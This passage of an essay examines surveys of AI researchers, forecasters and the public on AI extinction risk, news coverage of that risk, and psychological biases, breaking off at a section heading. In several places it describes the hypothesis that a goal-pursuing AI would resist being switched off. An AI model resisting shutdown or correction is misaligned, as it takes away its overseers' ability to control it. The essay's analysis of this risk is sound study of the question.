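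Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, about 68% of all the researchers thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as forecasts, since expertise in building AI evidently does not make people good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The researchers also misjudged how fast their field would move. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to have a 50% chance of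 solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI helped to solve one in 2026.

### Why so few name extinction first

In spring 2026 a much lower figure began to circulate, that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk. It comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024 they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers in people's own words and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories.

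About 130 researchers (3.4%) worried most about existential risk. Larger shares worried most about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%).

The Intelligibberish blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* turned the UCL survey's result into a claim about how many researchers worry at all. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, came close to making the same claim in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which continues "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that claim because each person could name only one worry.

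Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and all think AI is certain to flood the next election with lies. Their median estimate for extinction is 5%, but none of them names it when asked for their greatest worry. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it will come and how often they encounter it at work, while a probability measures only how likely it is. The figures of 5% and 3% could therefore both accurately describe the same people.

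The 3.4% figure for existential risk is also less exact than it looks, because the UCL team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together, the five categories cover at most 12%, since one answer could fall into as many as three of them. Some people who named malicious use may also have had an engineered plague in mind rather than a scam. Even so, the great majority of researchers put something else first.

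Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern 11 possible AI problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Fifty-four percent called misalignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

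*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls the level of concern among researchers "wildly out of step with" half of them giving a 10% chance of catastrophe. One possible explanation is that a researcher who writes "5%" means only that they can't rule catastrophe out. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace in defence of the survey, addresses the objection that such people would really endorse a far smaller number, such as 0.01%. If many of them would, the survey overstates how much danger researchers see. But they may also mean what they wrote and, like most people, not organise their working lives around the risk.

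### Tool or agent

Experts who have read much of the same research can still end up at opposite extremes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the example of two well-known computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that chance.)

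To find out what lies behind such differences, Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

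Whether AI will only ever be a tool is probably the most important question in the dispute. The argument about losing control of AI starts from a system that pursues a goal and therefore has reason to resist being switched off. If AI will only ever be a tool, that argument does not apply, however capable the tool becomes.

However, the sample did not divide neatly in two. Fifty-one percent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, 37% thought AIs would remain tools without goals, and 35% thought we could always turn them off. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

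Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the reason a system with a goal might resist shutdown. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

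Field's survey is convincing evidence of which beliefs experts tend to hold together, but much weaker evidence of why they hold them. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Many respondents accepted that AIs would try to preserve themselves without knowing the technical name for the idea, and when Field gave people a short text to read, their opinions barely changed. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

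### Specialists, skilled forecasters and the public

If AI researchers are poor at prediction, people with a proven record of it might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with "superforecasters", who have predicted near-term events with unusual accuracy. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 169 people from both groups made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The contest ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and gave participants incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively.

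Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of structured debate did little to narrow the gap.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the contest's shorter-range questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, however. According to Longterm Wiki, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to AI advances that then happened, and superforecasters only 9.7%. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to give less weight to their calm about AI. It does not show that the experts are right about extinction, because a forecaster can underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

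Ordinary people's probability estimates are much harder to use. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI under two sets of instructions. Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events as examples. That difference is too large to be a real change of opinion. Most people have probably never estimated the probability of such a catastrophe, and give a number that fits the scale they are shown.

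Since summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a more regular comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly these effects would come and how large they would be. AI industry leaders had much bolder expectations than the experts or the public.

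Wording also caused trouble for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had to revise its first report after readers noticed that one question asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The report had presented the answers as the panellists' own forecasts. Later questions have been more precise. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of all three groups estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people, first from any cause and then directly from AI. That threshold is much less open to interpretation than Pew's "major harm".

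### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with quite different knowledge. A machine-learning researcher knows how to build AI systems but may never have studied what would happen if they escaped control, which is what a safety researcher studies. Company staff can see systems that outsiders can't, and a forecaster may know little about AI but a lot about how often confident predictions fail. What journalists report as expert opinion therefore depends largely on which of these groups they treat as the experts.

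Selection bias is clearest among safety researchers, since few people would devote a career to preventing an AI catastrophe they thought was nearly impossible. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people at a private summit in February 2026. One commenter on the survey adds that people who expect human-level AI to be far away also have less reason to join the field. Those who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend such a summit. Safety researchers' high estimates of the risk may still be correct, but because of this selection, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

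Audiences can self-select in the same way. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the figure from the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The two surveys' questions were worded almost identically, but Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

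Critics have made the same complaint about Grace and colleagues' survey, because only 15% of the people contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics also declined, the results would be too pessimistic.

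AI Impacts has a good reply to the objection that people obsessed with extinction flooded the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, the team offered participants $50, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. An influx of worried respondents therefore can't explain the median, though it could have raised the mean, which depends much more on a few high answers.

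The UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem. The team invited 99,516 people, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Both teams also chose questions that suited their interests, and their supporters like to quote the answers. AI Impacts has long focused on existential risk, while the UCL researchers argue that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

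Money is another reason for caution. People who work for AI companies gain if the public welcomes AI, and they trust the industry more. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Some safety organisations rely on donors who fear AI, so they can have the opposite incentive.

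But financial interest probably explains little of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Among Pew's experts, 63% of those at companies and 55% of those at universities expected AI to be good for the country. That eight-point difference is much smaller than the 38-point gap between university experts and the public. Experts differed more by gender than by employer. 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect, though the women were still three times as likely to expect one as women in the general public. Academics may have their own interests, such as grants, status and fondness for their subject.

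### Which gap is real

The gap between experts and the public over AI's benefits is large, appears in both American and British data, and persists among experts who do not work for AI companies.

Surveys do not show that the public thinks severe harm from AI is less likely than AI researchers do. In Pew's survey, the public was more likely to expect major harm. About one in ten of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 25% or more, while 27% of American voters told The Argument in 2026 that extinction because of AI was likely. The two questions are too different, and were asked too far apart in time, for an exact comparison. Safety researchers stood out in Field's survey, which asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged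 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

The public does not seem to think that powerful AI is further away than experts do. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public sample thought it extremely or very likely that AI would think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. Like the public, most AI researchers worry first about lies, crime and jobs.

Experts and the public also have similar views on ordinary regulation, though Pew asked only about regulation by the US government, which would be a much smaller change than a treaty or a global halt. Researchers disagree even about whether AI progress should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one.

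The widest disagreement about how likely AI risks are, and how much priority they deserve, is between safety researchers and almost everyone else, including most of the people who build AI. People would probably be more hopeful about medicine and jobs if they knew what AI researchers believe. Whether they would also be more afraid of extinction might depend on which figure they heard, 5%, 16% or 3%.

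## The view that people have not been told

Some campaigners think people worry about AI risk without demanding action mainly because most people have never heard the case for it properly. The Existential Risk Observatory, which measures unprompted awareness, is the clearest example. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had a similar aim when it released the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. The signatories, who included more than 100 professors of AI and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center said experts still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks, and hoped the statement would help change that.

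### From awareness to action

In August 2026, two thirds of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents did not mention AI when listing possible causes of human extinction. People seldom demand protection from a danger they never think about, so politicians seldom hear about it from voters or work on it. The Observatory therefore believes that greater awareness makes serious measures, including American or global regulation, significantly more likely. In its earlier surveys, people who were aware of the risk often supported a government-ordered pause.

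This explanation is generous to the public because it assumes that nobody has given them a fair account of the danger, not that they are irrational or selfish. If people have never heard the argument about loss of control, their lack of concern doesn't mean they reject it.

The explanation is right only if news coverage omits or garbles the danger, and people who hear a clear account then want something done. The evidence on news coverage is good, but the evidence that people would want something done is much weaker.

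### How often extinction appears in the news

Journalists cover AI often. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched stories from more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI, compared with about 2% that mentioned climate change. Someone who follows the news will almost certainly hear about AI, but could easily miss the argument that it might kill everyone.

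*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best count of how often that argument appears in the news. It covers English-language articles about AI that national outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an AI model, identified the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk and sorted the harms into types. One article could report several types.

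| Type of harm | Share of the articles that reported harms |
|---|---|
| Societal (including jobs, deception and elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (including mental health and over-reliance) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (including abusive and violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential type covered human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control leading to war. It appeared in about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles about AI that Allaham and colleagues started with, or less than 3%. If the same proportion held in Simon's outlets, extinction would come up in about three news stories in every thousand, compared with about twenty for climate change.

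These figures are rough. GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately well with human readers', and a "mention" could be anything from a long explanation to half a sentence about the Terminator. The researchers also could not collect paywalled articles. The count ends in October 2024, almost two years before the alarms of 2026, so the share has probably risen.

Catastrophic misuse seems to get little attention too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI's harms from six countries over the same period. Of the American articles, 31% dealt with malicious use, mostly disinformation, cyberattacks and manipulation. Right-wing outlets wrote about officials making AI "woke", and left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content. Very few left-wing articles on misuse mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons. About 20% of the American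 articles covered AI safety and failures, a category that includes dangerous abilities but also systems that just work badly.

### What readers learn about the danger

Before ChatGPT, much reporting on AI centred on the industry. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to a later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The researchers complained that the coverage treated AI as a private commercial matter and undercut the role of public action. Someone who read only stories like these would have had little reason to think governments should be involved in AI.

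American newspapers were less gullible than this suggests. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was mostly cautious, and journalists wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. Articles were rosier when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. However, being cautious about products is different from warning about extinction, and coverage focused on the present leaves little room for superintelligence.

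ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 changed the amount and tone of news coverage of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The study used software to label the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, as well as who gives it and what it is about. Articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% of the total, and warnings became three times as common. Journalists also quoted more people and wrote more about executives and political leaders.

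Two of the researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Many of the later sentences concerned fraud and abuse, but the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also rose, from about 15% to about 29%.

This supports a modified version of the Observatory's complaint. After ChatGPT, readers heard more often that AI was dangerous, but they often weren't told how it could cause harm. Denise, who runs the garden centre in Ohio, could read ten times that experts warn of "AI risks" without learning why a machine without malice might resist being switched off.

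Some journalists did address extinction directly, to dismiss it. *Big bang, low bar* gives two examples from 2023. The editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and an article in the *Washington Post* called the risk purely hypothetical. An editor who tells readers that an argument is weak is not hiding it from them. AI researchers themselves disagree widely about the risk, so balanced reporting would have to include scepticism.

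Part of the confusion comes from the word "AI". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. On social media alone, "AI" can mean the program that picks which posts people see or a fake user that writes them. People also disagree about whether AI is an ordinary tool or something like a mind, and about whether to speed up or slow down its development. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people revert to the ideas they already have about AI.

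Journalists may also discourage action by making AI's advance sound unstoppable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found less hype than they expected, but they repeatedly found the idea of "open-ended technological inevitability". Even worried readers have no reason to ask for a treaty if they believe AI will advance whatever anyone does.

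### Where people get their news about AI

These studies mostly cover newspapers and news websites, and many people get their news elsewhere. In the Reuters Institute's latest worldwide survey, 54% of people got news from social media and video networks (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). Television reached 52%, and news organisations' own sites and apps reached 51% (Press Gazette, 2026). Some of the news people see on social media still comes from established news organisations.

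In the United States too, social media is the most common regular source of news, according to a Gallup poll from May reported in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). Only 7% of Americans relied much on AI tools for news, and 57% did not use them for this at all.

Surveys rarely ask where people learn about AI. The closest substitute is a question in the Pew Research Center's *Americans' main sources of information on various topics are diverse* (2026) about where people get information on the regulation of technology and media companies. The main source was the news media for 44% of adults and social media for 19%, while 17% said they got no information on the subject. The last two figures were each the highest for any of the survey's 11 topics, which also included gun laws, immigration and Social Security.

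The 17% fit the view that people have not been told. The 19% make the content analyses harder to interpret, because nobody knows how often extinction comes up in the short videos people watch on their phones. Some Americans may have come across the idea far more often than a count of newspaper articles suggests.

### Robots on the screen

Most people saw a film about a murderous machine long before they read a news story about one. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction and not from the state of the technology. One named the Pinocchio story, in which a machine like Commander Data in *Star Trek* longs to be human. Such stories could make people think the whole danger is fictional, or teach them the wrong version of it, in which robots hate us.

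Some evidence suggests that films shape how people imagine AI. The survey in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* found that people who thought screen AI was realistic were more likely to picture real AIs as apocalyptic robots or romantic partners than as tools that take jobs or spy on people. Some of the awareness that the Existential Risk Observatory measures may therefore come from films rather than from arguments about misaligned goals.

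Science fiction does not seem to turn its fans against AI. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,900 American adults. Among people who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who never watched it. People who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction, so the gap does not show that science fiction made them hopeful. Technology news may encourage both hope and worry. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box.

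### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

If people do lack information about extinction, the obvious remedy is to publish more of it. Critics object that such stories draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people, whom they recruited through Prolific:

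- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

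The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When some participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale instead, the rise was too small to rule out chance.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result that supported the critics came from the second experiment, where the same headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The drop was borderline statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

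The experiments are strong evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. In every group of the third experiment, people still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

Institutions may behave differently from individual readers, because parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, raises this objection and notes that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at the political side and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew while people were discussing extinction.

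Campaigners can apparently warn about extinction without harming other causes. But five alarming headlines, more than most people read about extinction in a month, moved the average answer by only about a quarter of a point. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about as high as the impact of present harms. That is odd if they were picturing everyone's death, though many may have given high ratings to everything.

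### Whether people believe the messenger

A warning also has to come from somebody people believe. Many of the best-known warnings come from executives whose companies sell AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Journalists pass these warnings on, but worldwide trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, according to The Online Citizen.

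The poll does not support the idea that people ignore the warnings because they distrust the people who give them. It also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned and distrustful. Distrust may even add to the fear. If Denise thinks the head of an AI company is reckless and greedy, she has more reason to worry about what he is building, even if she discounts everything he says about it.

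Distrust probably does more to confuse people about what to do. When an executive says that AI might kill everyone and then announces a new model, the two messages are hard to reconcile, and some listeners will decide that he doesn't really mean the first.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Several critics argue that he doesn't mean it. They say a machine that could destroy the world must be extraordinarily powerful, so the warning is also an advertisement. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in the business magazine *Fortune*, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Richard Seymour makes it from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that when insiders talk of extinction, they mean that their work deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that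 stories of rogue AI attract publicity as well as investors, and considers the companies' damage to the environment a greater threat. Ball (2026) argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the industry itself has imposed on everyone else.

A more elaborate version is that AI companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with cigarette companies, which met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies used a different tactic. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination. Executives began to talk about the end of civilisation, which, in his account, made those problems look small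 and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and according to Kayser-Bril none of the executives who signed kept to it. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a plan, although the timing is suggestive. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was useful and promoted it. The European Union also went on to adopt the AI Act in 2024, though he accuses von der Leyen of pushing to weaken it. Another weakness in his argument comes from his own observation that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. If telling people that a product might kill them were good for business, it is surprising that no earlier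 industry discovered this.

The supposed marketing may not work, at least on the public. Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned with safety. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-measurement firm Carma, found that Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, while OpenAI received 22%. Anthropic's emphasis on safety also did not win it much more favourable coverage than its rivals received. Investors may respond differently, and they matter more to a company that needs billions of dollars for chips.

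The best reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing is that many people who give them have nothing to sell. Turing and Wiener worried about machines escaping control before there was an AI industry. The professors who signed the 2023 statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to outlaw the product that the warnings supposedly advertise.

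Warnings from staff who resign are also hard to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in 2026 because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic, thinks Coxon's scenario is absurd and tells readers not to worry about it. But he accepts that Coxon's account helps show what people inside the two companies believe. If staff say such things to each other in private, their warnings are not merely meant to impress investors.

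Sincerity does not make them right. Someone can give up a well-paid job for a mistaken belief, and people who work together all day may talk one another into one. Writing for a British campaign against AI, Jones (2026) complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that Coxon gave little detail about how the disaster would happen and no evidence for it. Jones also says that journalists repeat round numbers without asking where they come from. One example is the 10% chance that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave for AI killing everyone in the next ten years or so.

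The critics and the campaigners both think the press repeats alarming claims about AI without explaining or examining them. The Existential Risk Observatory expects a proper explanation to frighten people, while Jones expects it to reassure them.

### What happened when scientists told people more

The information deficit model is the idea that people disagree with experts because they lack information. Sociologists coined the name as a criticism, and scientists have spent decades finding out how far information alone can reduce the disagreement.

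Knowledge does make some difference. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had more favourable attitudes to it, but only slightly. On climate change, Ranney and Clark (2016) found that both conservative and liberal Americans became more likely to accept that the planet was warming after reading about 400 words on how greenhouse gases trap heat. Vague articles about "AI dangers" leave out this kind of explanation.

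On contested subjects, however, people often use what they know to defend the side they are already on. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 Americans on science and arithmetic and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. Opposing sides disagreed more among people with high scores than among people with low scores, and those with the highest scores were not the most worried.

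Moving people from belief to action is harder still. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions about climate change on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most effective raised belief in climate change by about 2%, and none increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees. Smoking is a more encouraging precedent, since adult smoking in the United States has fallen from over 40% in the mid-1960s to just over 10%. But the decline took two generations, and governments also taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors.

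AI risk differs from these cases in ways that both help and hinder the campaigners. Although liberals and conservatives have begun to diverge on AI, Americans' views of it still follow party lines less closely than their views of climate change, so new information may meet less resistance. But AI researchers are deeply divided over extinction, so they can't tell the public that nearly all of them agree, as climate scientists can. People can therefore doubt that AI will kill everyone without being ignorant of anything experts have established.

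Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about threats to jobs and children did best.

The Observatory reports that some of the people its surveys count as unaware still support measures such as a government-mandated pause. They evidently did not need to think of AI as a cause of extinction to want the government to halt it. Conversely, Denise could watch an excellent documentary on loss of control, remember every step of the argument, and still know nothing about how an international halt would work or whether China would comply with it.

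## The view that psychology is the obstacle

Some writers believe that most people, however well informed, would agree with most of the argument about losing control of AI and then return to their everyday concerns. In their view, people grasp dangers such as extinction so poorly that they can know about one without feeling threatened. People also tend to defend the social order they live in, and so resist the idea that it has to change.

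Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). A bias, in this field, is an error that most people make in the same direction, so asking more people does not cancel it out. He observed that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". He suspected that they think about extinction the way they think about myths and films. He admitted that this observation was anecdotal and that psychologists had not yet run experiments on existential risk. They have since run some, but most of the evidence still comes from research on other topics.

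### Dangers nobody remembers

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a famous 1973 demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most subjects thought that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". But when Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters, they did not find the pattern that availability predicts.

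The evidence on how people judge risk is stronger. Yudkowsky describes research from the 1970s in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Their errors closely followed how often two newspapers reported each kind of death. People living on flood plains often refused even heavily subsidised insurance, and seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen.

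People may underestimate the chance of human extinction because they have no memory of such an event. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Early campaigners against the bomb addressed people who had lived through the Second World War and knew what had happened to Hiroshima. People have no memory of a comparable AI disaster.

### Growth mistaken for a straight line

People reliably underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding experiment in 1975. Timmers and Wagenaar illustrate the problem in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* with a yearly index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Five years later the index should be 22,026, which many readers find hard to believe. In the 1975 experiment, most people who saw such numbers answered as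 if the growth exponent were about a fifth of its true size.

During the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave 227 students at Swiss universities a more realistic problem. If a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number grows by 26% a day, how many cases will it have in 30 days?

- Someone who thinks in straight lines takes 26% of 974, which is about 253, and adds that number every day. The answer is 974 + (30 × 253), or about 8,600.
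- In reality the 26% applies to a larger number each day. The answer is 974 × 1.26<sup>30</sup>, or about a million.

The median guess was 15,000, much closer to the straight-line estimate than to the correct answer. Other students heard the same growth described as cases doubling every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, which was closer but still only a quarter of the correct answer. In both groups, most students guessed too low, even though most had expected the others to do so.

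Exponential growth bias has an excellent replication record, with studies finding it in questions about savings, pollution and epidemics. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even advanced training in mathematics does not remove it. The bias can also affect politics. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast told some Americans that many people wrongly imagine the coronavirus spreading at a steady pace (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Those Americans then estimated its growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than people who had not been told this. In another experiment, people who built up their forecast in three-day steps also became more supportive. If the instructions had no effect, differences in support this large would occur by chance only about once in 40 or 50 tries.

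*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI and describes AI capabilities as doubling every seven months. If an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every seven months, it can do 32-hour tasks after 35 months. Someone who expected the length to grow by one hour every seven months would have predicted six-hour tasks.

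A straight-line forecast is a mistake only if progress is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the data fit an S-shaped curve whose steepest point has already passed. AI's rapid progress since they wrote it in February makes an early slowdown look doubtful, but they are right that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

The larger problem is that ordinary people do not expect slower progress than experts do, judging by the Pew Research Center's comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on two difficult tests, and reports that experts underestimated it even more. If this bias toward underestimating progress explained why people are calm about AI, researchers should be at least as calm as everyone else.

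### How bad the end of everyone seems

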